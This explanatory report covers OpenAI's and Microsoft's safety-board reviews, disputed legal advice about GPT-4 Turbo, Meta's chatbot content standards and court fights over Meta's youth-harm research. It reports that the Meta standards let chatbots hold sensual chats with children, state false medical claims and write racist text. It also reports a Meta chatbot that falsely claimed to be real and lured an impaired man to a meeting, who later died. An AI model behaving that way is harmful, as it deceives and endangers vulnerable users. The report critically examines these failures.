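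Microsoft (2023) described the process in a submission to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the process in 2021, before any law required one, and together defined capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold had to go through review before its first release or a later deployment. For each review, staff wrote detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each finished product.

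OpenAI (2023) wrote in its submission that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. On paper, neither company could release such a model without the board's agreement. The board had no say over whether to train a model. Neither company's description of the board gives its members' names, their number or the voting rules.

The two companies also did not say who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. They gave lawyers no part in that decision, which depended on what the model could do. A lawyer could interpret the rule but would have needed engineers to measure the model's capabilities.

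GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in much longer documents. People could reasonably disagree about whether it needed a safety board review. Someone could have argued that there was nothing new to approve because the board had already reviewed GPT-4. But Microsoft's description of the board covered later deployments as well as first releases, and a cheaper model that accepts longer documents may be open to new kinds of misuse. Eleven days before the announcement, OpenAI sent the British government a submission that cited the board as evidence of the company's caution.

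### What Murati said under oath

Murati testified in a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before a trial. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth when he said the legal department had determined that the model could skip the safety board, and she replied, "No."

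After talking to Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel who also signed OpenAI's exit letters. She found "misalignment" between the two men and confirmed that what they said was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives a similar account of the testimony. Neither journalist names the model, but Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo identified it in court as GPT-4 Turbo.

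Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman's account of the legal position differed from Kwon's, because she spoke to both men and was under oath. It is weaker evidence of what the lawyers had advised, because Peters reports that Kwon's account did not match Altman's but does not report what Kwon said. Kwon might have said that nobody had asked him, that he had given a more qualified answer, or that the model did need a review.

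Murati's answer that Altman was not telling the truth was her own understanding, and there are innocent explanations for the mismatch. Altman might have spoken to a different lawyer or asked a narrower question than the one that mattered. No American law in 2023 required OpenAI to put a model before this board. A lawyer who told him so would have been right, and Altman could have turned "no law requires this review" into "legal says we don't need the review" without noticing the change. But the companies had promised the review voluntarily, so their own rules could still have required it.

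Other accounts make a deliberate falsehood more plausible but do not prove one. Murati told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a 52-page memo to the directors. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he had withheld information from them for years and that they learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Fortune, 2024).

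Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and so may gain if people trust OpenAI less. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that his removal had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She would probably have left that out if she were only trying to damage him.

Altman's reported replies were general. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," but reports no answer from him about the legal department. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them. OpenAI's lawyers mainly attacked Musk's motives for suing. The sworn accusation therefore has no detailed public answer, and Kwon is the person best placed to settle the matter.

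### Two earlier disputes about GPT-4

Press reports and some of the testimony mix up two earlier disputes, both of which also concern the safety board and Altman's candour.

In late 2022, according to press accounts, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved several features planned for GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had not approved all of them.

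The other dispute concerns Microsoft's 2022 test of a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. According to the NZ Herald, he also said that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

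Microsoft later confirmed that the test in India had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, one of its directors, learned about it informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. But Madhyamam also writes that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, Altman may not have known either, which would make his silence at the meeting much less damning.

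| | Who said or did what | Did the safety board approve? | Lawyers' known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features, late 2022 | Altman reportedly told the directors that the safety board had approved them | Reportedly not all of them | None |
| India test, 2022 | Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users | Reportedly not before the test | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman told Murati that the legal department had said no review was needed | Murati says she sent it for review; the outcome is not public | Altman cited their advice, and Kwon's account differed |

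Altman's statement about the GPT-4 features concerned an approval that the directors could look up, and Toner did. In the India case, Microsoft broke the rule first, and the criticism of OpenAI is that it did little afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The claim about GPT-4 Turbo was harder to check than either, because it concerned confidential legal advice rather than a record of approvals.

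The India test also showed how little power the safety board had in practice. Its authority depended on each company submitting its models for review and accepting the decision, and Microsoft could skip both steps without any known penalty. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself posed no significant risk. Her concern, AIChief reports, was the need "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". OpenAI's lawyers then got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, which may be true but has no bearing on whether OpenAI and Microsoft followed their own rule.

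### What the trial decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had turned OpenAI into a profit-making business, betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Altman to be removed as a director.

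Musk's lawyers used the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a small part of this case, as evidence that Altman could not be trusted with the charity's mission. The day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on charities for Musk's side. Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

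Molo's version conflicts with that of Murati, who said she made sure the model went through the safety board. Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, so his answer adds no evidence that the release went unreviewed. Murati's version is more reliable because she was directly involved and a lawyer's contention is not evidence. The broader point holds on her version too. If Altman did misstate the legal advice, the directors had reason to care even though Murati's check prevented any harm.

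On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had decided only "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the lawsuit an "after-the-fact contrivance" meant to sabotage a competitor.

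The court therefore made no finding about GPT-4 Turbo, including whether Altman had told Murati the truth. A verdict on the merits might not have settled that question, since the jury could have decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust without deciding what Kwon had advised about the model. Murati's account became public because Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility.

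### The WilmerHale review

An outside law firm, WilmerHale, had already had a chance to look into the matter. It reviewed the events around Altman's removal after he returned as chief executive in November 2023, conducting dozens of interviews and examining 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported on it the same day.

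WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors. It concluded that the directors had broad discretion to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That conclusion leaves open whether particular things he had told his colleagues were true. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, announced that it had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for the company.

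According to the summary, the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That seems to conflict with TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), which describes the India test as one of the red flags that led to Altman's removal. Both could be accurate if the directors thought the products were safe enough but no longer trusted what Altman told them about safety procedures. This is consistent with McCauley's testimony that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman was telling them.

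OpenAI's summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust, so nobody outside the process can tell whether WilmerHale looked into the claim about GPT-4 Turbo. The firm reportedly wrote no report, so there may be no fuller document to publish or to demand in a lawsuit. That protects OpenAI in litigation, but the directors who heard the findings cannot later show anyone exactly what the investigators told them, and the public has only the company's version.

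### Why "legal says it is fine" ends an argument

When an executive says a model's error rate is low, a safety team can ask for the test results and rerun the test, but it cannot check confidential legal advice this way. Engineers also rarely know enough law to judge the advice. If the chief executive is the one passing it on, asking for proof can look like an accusation.

Murati could check because she was a senior executive who could go directly to the general counsel. An engineer several levels below her would probably have had to trust the claim or ask a lawyer who had no obligation to discuss advice given to someone else. The lawyer may never learn that someone is using their name to justify a decision, so a claim about legal advice can weaken a safety commitment without the legal department doing anything.

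Advice passed on by word of mouth also loses important details. A lawyer's answer applies to a particular question and set of facts. For example, a lawyer might say that no review is necessary provided the new model is no more capable than the old one. That condition is the most important part of the advice, but an impatient executive is more likely to drop it than any other part, and engineers are the people best able to tell whether it holds.

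Murati's response shows that a company can handle such a dispute without resolving who was right. An unnecessary review takes some staff time and may cause a delay, whereas a mistaken exemption could put an untested model in front of millions of people. It is therefore sensible to send the model to the board by default whenever the advice is disputed. In this case, though, that depended on one executive being suspicious enough to ask.

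### What a written opinion would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had required anyone who claimed a legal exemption to send the safety board a dated, signed note from the general counsel. A note about GPT-4 Turbo might have read like this:

> You asked whether the rules agreed with Microsoft require a review of this model. They require one for any model above the capability threshold. The research team told me on Monday that this model is below it. If that is correct, the rules do not require a review.

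The safety board could have checked this immediately. A member who had seen higher test scores could have corrected the research team's statement, and a Microsoft member could have objected that the companies had agreed on a different rule. Kwon would have known exactly what OpenAI was attributing to him. If he had never given the advice, there would have been no note, and under such a rule the model would have gone to review without Murati having to choose between two colleagues' accounts. There would also have been a document to accompany Murati's deposition, showing who knew what and when.

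Sending the safety board privileged advice in such a note could have forfeited the privilege, because the board included Microsoft. Courts sometimes let two parties share advice without losing protection when they have a common legal interest, but a shared commercial interest is usually not enough. It would be safer for the general counsel to send the board a short notice giving the rule, the assumed facts and the conclusion, and to keep the detailed legal analysis private. An opponent could still argue that the notice had waived privilege over the rest of the advice.

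Putting legal advice in writing would not guarantee that it was good. A general counsel who wants to please the chief executive can sign a weak opinion, and lawyers who worry about being blamed may take longer or ask for a review in every case. A written opinion also could not have stopped Microsoft from skipping the safety board in India. The board would still have needed the power to reject the lawyer's conclusion and insist on a review.

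Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and that the committee gained the authority to delay launches until it was satisfied about safety. Safety staff who doubt a claimed exemption now have a body without the chief executive on it that can delay a release. But the committee can act only on what it learns about, and OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* does not require an executive who cites legal advice to put that advice in writing.

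## Meta's chatbot rules and the lawyers who approved them

Meta's legal staff approved written rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The rules record the approval, so the lawyers' involvement is better established than in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, where nobody has produced any legal advice. It is still unclear which passages the lawyers read and what they said about them.

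### What the rules allowed

An internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", told the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots which replies to treat as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. The rules covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and a range of AI characters that users can talk to as if they were people. Both were open to anyone aged 13 or over when the rules became public.

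Jeff Horwitz of Reuters saw a copy of the document and described it in two articles on 14 August 2025, both collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta confirmed that it was genuine.

The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to describe a child's looks admiringly. One example concerned an eight-year-old. The standards barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

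The standards barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend", but allowed it to make false statements about medicine. They banned hate speech, with an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race, which allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, if it labelled the story as untrue.

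Other rules were stricter. Meta AI had to refuse requests for nude images of the singer Taylor Swift, even with a disclaimer. Violent images could show an adult being punched but not death or gore.

The document stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That caveat is sensible in a grading manual, because contractors who score a chatbot's replies need to know the outer limit as well as the ideal answer. But it does little to excuse the passages on minors, since the outer limit protects children when a chatbot behaves badly.

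Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving minors were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta removed the examples only after Horwitz asked about them. It kept the provisions on false information and on romantic role play with adults. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, it declined to provide the updated document.

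If Stone was right that other Meta policies already prohibited these conversations, the approved manual contradicted those policies. The reviewers may have missed a few examples in a very long document, or someone may have added the examples after the review. Stone did not explain in his statement how the error happened.

### What a legal approval covers

A lawyer reviewing rules like these normally considers whether a reply would break the law and whether the company could defend it against a lawsuit or a regulator. Whether the reply would hurt the reader is a separate question. The American Bar Association's model rules allow lawyers to raise moral and social considerations in their advice but do not require them to.

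If 10 million people ask a chatbot about an illness, one in 10,000 gets a dangerously false answer, and one in 100 of those acts on it, the chatbot harms ten people. The lawyer may correctly predict that none of them will sue, because they may never connect their illness with the conversation and would find it hard to prove the link. A doctor reviewing the same rule would ask why the company accepts ten injuries that a stricter rule could prevent.

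Legal approval is also easy to get where there is little law. American legislators had written very few rules specifically for chatbots when Meta released its characters in early 2024. The First Amendment protects much false and hateful speech, whereas Germany, for example, treats incitement to hatred as a crime. A lawyer's approval of the passage on race would therefore mean little outside the countries whose law the lawyer had considered.

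### How a false cancer treatment could pass every reviewer

One example in the standards was a chatbot telling someone that advanced colon cancer "is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals." The standards acknowledged that this was obviously wrong but permitted it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate".

Nobody outside Meta knows what the reviewers discussed, but each could have approved this example by doing their own job competently.

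| Reviewer | What they might check | Why the quartz reply could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Does it break a law, or expose Meta to a lawsuit it would lose? | Chats begin with a warning about errors, and the reply describes a treatment without recommending it |
| Public policy staff | Does it break one of Meta's own rules? | Meta has no rule requiring accuracy |
| Engineer | Can contractors grade replies consistently? | They can spot "I recommend" easily but cannot check every medical claim |
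| Ethicist | Would a ban cost users more than it protects them? | A ban on false statements might also block fiction and jokes |

A chatbot that told a cancer patient "I recommend chemotherapy" would break the standards despite giving sensible advice, while the false quartz reply complied with them. This distinction makes sense as protection against liability, because a company takes on more legal risk by giving personal medical advice than by discussing medicine in general, but it makes much less sense for the patient, who needs to know whether the treatment works.

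The rule about the British royal has a similar logic. Defamation generally involves presenting a falsehood as fact, so labeling the story untrue would help Meta in court. The label would no longer protect the person in the story once somebody had copied the text without it.

Reviewers can also miss what a document leaves out. The standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from suggesting a meeting. In March 2025, a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man cognitively impaired by a stroke, that she was real, and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. Someone who first listed the product's likely users, including confused and lonely people, would have had a better chance of noticing the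 gap than a lawyer checking the standards line by line.

### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta accepted some of this material. In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), she distinguished a platform that lets a user post troubling content from a company that produces the content itself. She said the law has not settled what follows from this distinction, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question."

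Lawyers at social media companies have long relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers used to that work ask whether the company may leave a post up. But no user wrote the quartz reply, so Meta cannot as easily attribute it to someone else.

Older publishing law gives Meta some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, holding that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But that publisher had neither written nor edited the guide, whereas Meta built and trained the system that produces the replies. Meta could answer that it does not choose each sentence and that users' questions shape what a chatbot writes. The standards weaken this defence for any reply they list as acceptable,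 because Meta's staff had considered and approved the wording in advance. Approving a bad example in writing can therefore leave a company worse off in court than if nobody had reviewed it.

### What the court documents show about who decided

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. On 7 November 2025 he won an order that added chatbot records to the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had argued that chatbots were irrelevant and that producing the records was "entirely infeasible" so close to trial. Litigation lawyers routinely make such objections, but if this one had succeeded, the public might never have seen the best available evidence of how Meta decided what its chatbots could do.

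Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal emails and messages that the state filed and that became public in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to creating romantic characters that depicted minors for adults to talk to, saying he did not believe this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters.

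Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apparently wanted some restrictions on the chatbots, but fewer than his staff had proposed. An employee reported in February 2024 that he thought chatbots should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. According to the summary of a meeting that month, he wanted an approach "less restrictive than proposed", based on choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a "Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

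These accounts of Zuckerberg's views are second-hand, since the state's filing cites no messages that he wrote. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said the documents showed Zuckerberg ordering protections for younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message. But a ban on explicit conversations would not cover the sensual ones that the standards permitted, so both rules could have been in force without anyone at Meta seeing a conflict.

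The messages Reuters reports include no advice from a lawyer. Meta may not have consulted its lawyers at that stage, or attorney-client privilege may have kept their messages out of the filing. The date when legal staff approved the standards is not public. If they approved them after Zuckerberg had set the direction, a lawyer who disliked the standards but thought them lawful would have had little ground to refuse, because professional rules leave lawful business decisions to the client.

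### Inquiries and changes since August 2025

Meta had received official questions about its chatbots well before the standards leaked. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about them in September 2023. In May 2025, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play, 28 state attorneys general wrote to the company, and the Alaska Department of Law gave 10 June as the deadline for a reply. Legal departments normally handle such letters, so Meta's lawyers had good reason to reread the rules that summer. The passages on minors stayed in place until Horwitz asked about them in August.

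The day after his articles appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate subcommittee inquiry. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) accused Meta of approving harmful content "behind legal word games". He demanded every draft and marked-up version of the standards, including regional variants, and documents showing who decided to revise them, when and why. Those drafts could show whether the lawyers saw the examples involving minors. In *Hawley Letter to Meta*, sent on 18 September, Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg that recent testimony had widened the inquiry. By March 2026 Meta had not fully answered senators' requests on child safety and privacy, according to Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026). No drafts of the standards have become public.

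Forty-four attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies about sexual conversations with children (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots' effects on young people.

In October 2025 Meta announced the kind of control its staff had reportedly sought 19 months earlier. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. Parents could not turn off the general assistant (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it had built a new version for them (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026). *Meta Pauses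 Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that the new characters would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. In April Meta was giving parents more information about their teenagers' AI chats, but The American Bazaar (2026) did not report that the characters had returned.

The law has also changed since the lawyers approved the standards. California now requires chatbot operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a human. A lawyer reviewing the standards today would therefore have a legal reason to raise at least one of their gaps.

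Torrez won his case, although the verdict did not settle who was responsible for the chatbot rules. On 24 March 2026 a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. Hendrix (2026), in *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case*, explains that the state had accused Meta of making false public statements about the safety of its platforms. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance, Fortune (2026) reported. The New Mexico Department of Justice lists reforms on matters such as teenagers' accounts, nude images and time limits.

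On 26 August Meta also reached a settlement with other states worth up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. The terms described by the California Attorney General's Office are about social media and include an independent compliance auditor. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" that day (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez was already working with New Mexico legislators on child safety bills that would cover chatbots (Fortune, 2026).

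## Meta's lawyers and its research on harm to young users

Meta's research on harm to young users concerned Facebook, Instagram and virtual reality, not AI models. It is relevant here because Meta also develops frontier AI, and court records show in unusual detail how its lawyers dealt with staff who were studying whether its products hurt people. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that attorney-client privilege, which normally keeps legal advice confidential, did not protect some of the lawyers' advice. Two judges in California considered the same messages and ruled the other way.

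### How the advice came to light

Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, told Congress in 2021 that the company knew its products took a psychological toll on users. Jason Sattizahn, a neuroscientist who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that the company then tightened its control over research (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). He said that researchers on sensitive subjects, such as safety and young people, had to send their plans, data and reports to an assigned legal partner for approval at every stage. He also alleged that Meta softened statements in reports, erased some findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed.

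Another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified with Sattizahn. Senator Grassley said that Meta's lawyers had reportedly told her to make sure her work did not put the company "at risk" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2026). Savage (2025) quoted Meta's reply that its lawyers had long worked with research teams and that there was nothing controversial about their advice. By Grassley's account, Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he complained that it was breaking children's privacy law, so he has a grievance against the company. The messages in Meta's files are stronger evidence, because the people who wrote them probably did not expect a judge to read them.

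Those messages surfaced through lawsuits. In October 2022, the federal courts began gathering cases about social media and teenagers' mental health in the Northern District of California. A year later, the District of Columbia sued Meta separately in its own Superior Court under consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over documents in January 2024. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents might contain legal advice and told Meta. Meta demanded their return as privileged, a step known as a clawback, so the District had to argue about them partly from memory.

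Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents in private and described them in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* on 23 October 2025. All four are conversations between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, so she saw the lawyers' advice second-hand. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of the research showing that Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The District recalled that this advice came from outside counsel. In a third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth concerned a presentation to Meta's executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

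Williams noted that the lawyers advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their work. These words cover advice as different as updating a slide, which may correct a mistake, and blocking a study, which prevents anyone from learning the answer.

### Judge Williams's reasoning

The District first argued that Meta had lost its privilege through poor record-keeping. A company that withholds documents must list them in a privilege log and describe them well enough for its opponent to assess the claim. Williams considered Meta's log insufficient but rejected the argument, because she had read the documents herself and both sides accepted that they generally contained privileged communications. She assumed that they did for the rest of the ruling.

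The District then argued that Meta had given up its privilege by talking publicly about the same subject. In October 2021, Meta's president of global affairs had denied that the company commissioned research and then buried it. Meta had also let its researchers give testimony that, according to the District, contradicted their own messages. Williams rejected this argument too. A company gives up privilege by revealing a specific piece of legal advice, or by disclosing advice selectively to gain an advantage in court. Neither the executive nor the researchers had revealed any legal advice.

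The District won on the crime-fraud exception. It had to show probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that Meta had consulted its lawyers for help with a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. Williams relied on earlier decisions that extend the exception to other misconduct that undermines the basic premises of the adversary system, in which opposing sides put their evidence before a court.

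Williams noted that the California litigation was under way by 6 October 2022, about five weeks before the first message. Lawyers were therefore advising researchers to change their work on teenagers while Meta was already defending lawsuits on the subject. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice designed to obscure its liability, but added in a footnote that she had not decided whether it actually did so.

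The first two conversations support her conclusion best. According to the researchers, the lawyers wanted the passages removed because investigators could use them, not because they were wrong. Her general reasoning is easier to challenge, because lawyers routinely try to limit their clients' liability, often during a lawsuit, and she did not identify any evidence that had disappeared.

Meta made much the same objection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), a spokesperson called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that no research findings had been deleted or destroyed.

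### What the California judges decided

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handles disputes over evidence in the federal litigation, ruled on the same four documents on 12 January 2026. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length from a version that the legal database Westlaw dates to June. Kang agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy relevant evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, can lose the protection of privilege. He then considered whether the research had been destroyed or altered in this way.

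Two of the conversations were about a proposal for a study called MYST. Researchers had discussed changing its wording, but one wrote that the language "ultimately" stayed as it was. Meta had already handed over seven versions of the study and confirmed that it had kept versions from before the lawyers gave their advice. Kang found that the two disputed messages in the conversation about redesigning the study did not mention changing or destroying evidence. Meta had archived the earlier drafts of those study documents.

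Meta's lawyers had suggested several changes to the slides for executives, and those slides did change. Here too, Meta said it still had the versions from before their advice. Kang concluded that nobody had destroyed evidence, since the plaintiffs could compare the old text with the new. He ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions but let it keep the lawyers' advice secret. If the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could ask again.

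A state judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, reached a similar result three days later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes her ruling that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of a client's future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it. This applies only if the company does not destroy evidence about the research or conceal it in litigation. Opponents may therefore tell a jury that a company changed a study or never published it, but they may not see the legal advice behind the decision.

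The state attorneys general tried again to pierce Meta's privilege claims. On 18 May Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its in-house lawyers had wanted to alter, but again kept the messages about it privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The court unsealed the order in June. If this was the deck from the January ruling, the states had waited four months for the comparison that was supposed to make the lawyers' messages unnecessary.

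### The appeal and the business lobby's objection

MLex's *DC judge requires Meta to turn over clawed-back documents to AG* (2026) reports that on 5 January Williams refused to reconsider her ruling and gave Meta a week to produce the documents. Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. She also gave a new reason for her ruling, that the messages were direct evidence of the consumer fraud the District alleged.

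Meta asked the District's Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an order by which a higher court corrects a lower one before the case ends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, supported the request and disputed both of Williams's reasons. They argued that if advice that "obfuscates" liability counts as misconduct, almost any advice about reducing legal risk could lose its protection. They also argued that if privilege disappears because messages are relevant to an alleged fraud, any opponent who alleges fraud can demand a company's legal advice. They said Williams had not explained how private conversations about research had helped Meta mislead the public.

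The Chamber also defended the practice of editing. Lawyers commonly tell staff not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion, and not to write phrases such as "this is negligence" when they are not qualified to judge. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers on avoiding "the Internal Document from Hell". The Chamber argued that if courts expose this kind of advice, companies will stop seeking it and may censor their own writing more heavily.

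In July the Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges said they could grant the writ only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. That standard is very hard to meet, so the denial does not mean that the court would have reached Williams's conclusion itself.

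### Lawyers giving business advice

At trial in Oakland in August, the states suing Meta wanted Sattizahn to tell the jury that the company's in-house lawyers had pressed him to change his findings. Meta objected that those conversations were legal advice. The judge was Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had presided over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused a blanket ban and would consider each conversation separately. She generally viewed a lawyer's comments on research still in progress as business advice, which privilege does not cover even when the advice concerns risk. Under the primary-purpose test that federal courts in California use, she thought such comments served mainly to shape the research. However, she held that one exhibit was a lawyer's legal opinion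 and stayed protected.

She also explained what a witness could say when the advice was privileged. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change a report and the company then issues a revised version, the lawyer's instruction stays secret, but the researcher can generally testify about what the original contained. A jury could then compare the two versions and draw its own conclusions about the changes.

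The ruling had little practical effect. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Sattizahn's research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media, and five days later Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states ended the trial (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The District of Columbia is part of the settlement and could receive up to $130 million (Gathright, *D.C. Could Receive Up to $130 Million From Meta*, 2026). An appeal court is therefore unlikely to examine either Gonzalez Rogers's view or Williams's reasoning in full.

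### Why the judges disagreed

Part of the explanation is the standard of proof. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a lawyer's edit was meant to hide evidence might find probable cause, to which courts attach no fixed number. But a 40% chance would not meet the standard that the federal appeals court for California has applied, which requires the claim to be more likely true than not. Kang pointed out that he and Williams were applying different law.

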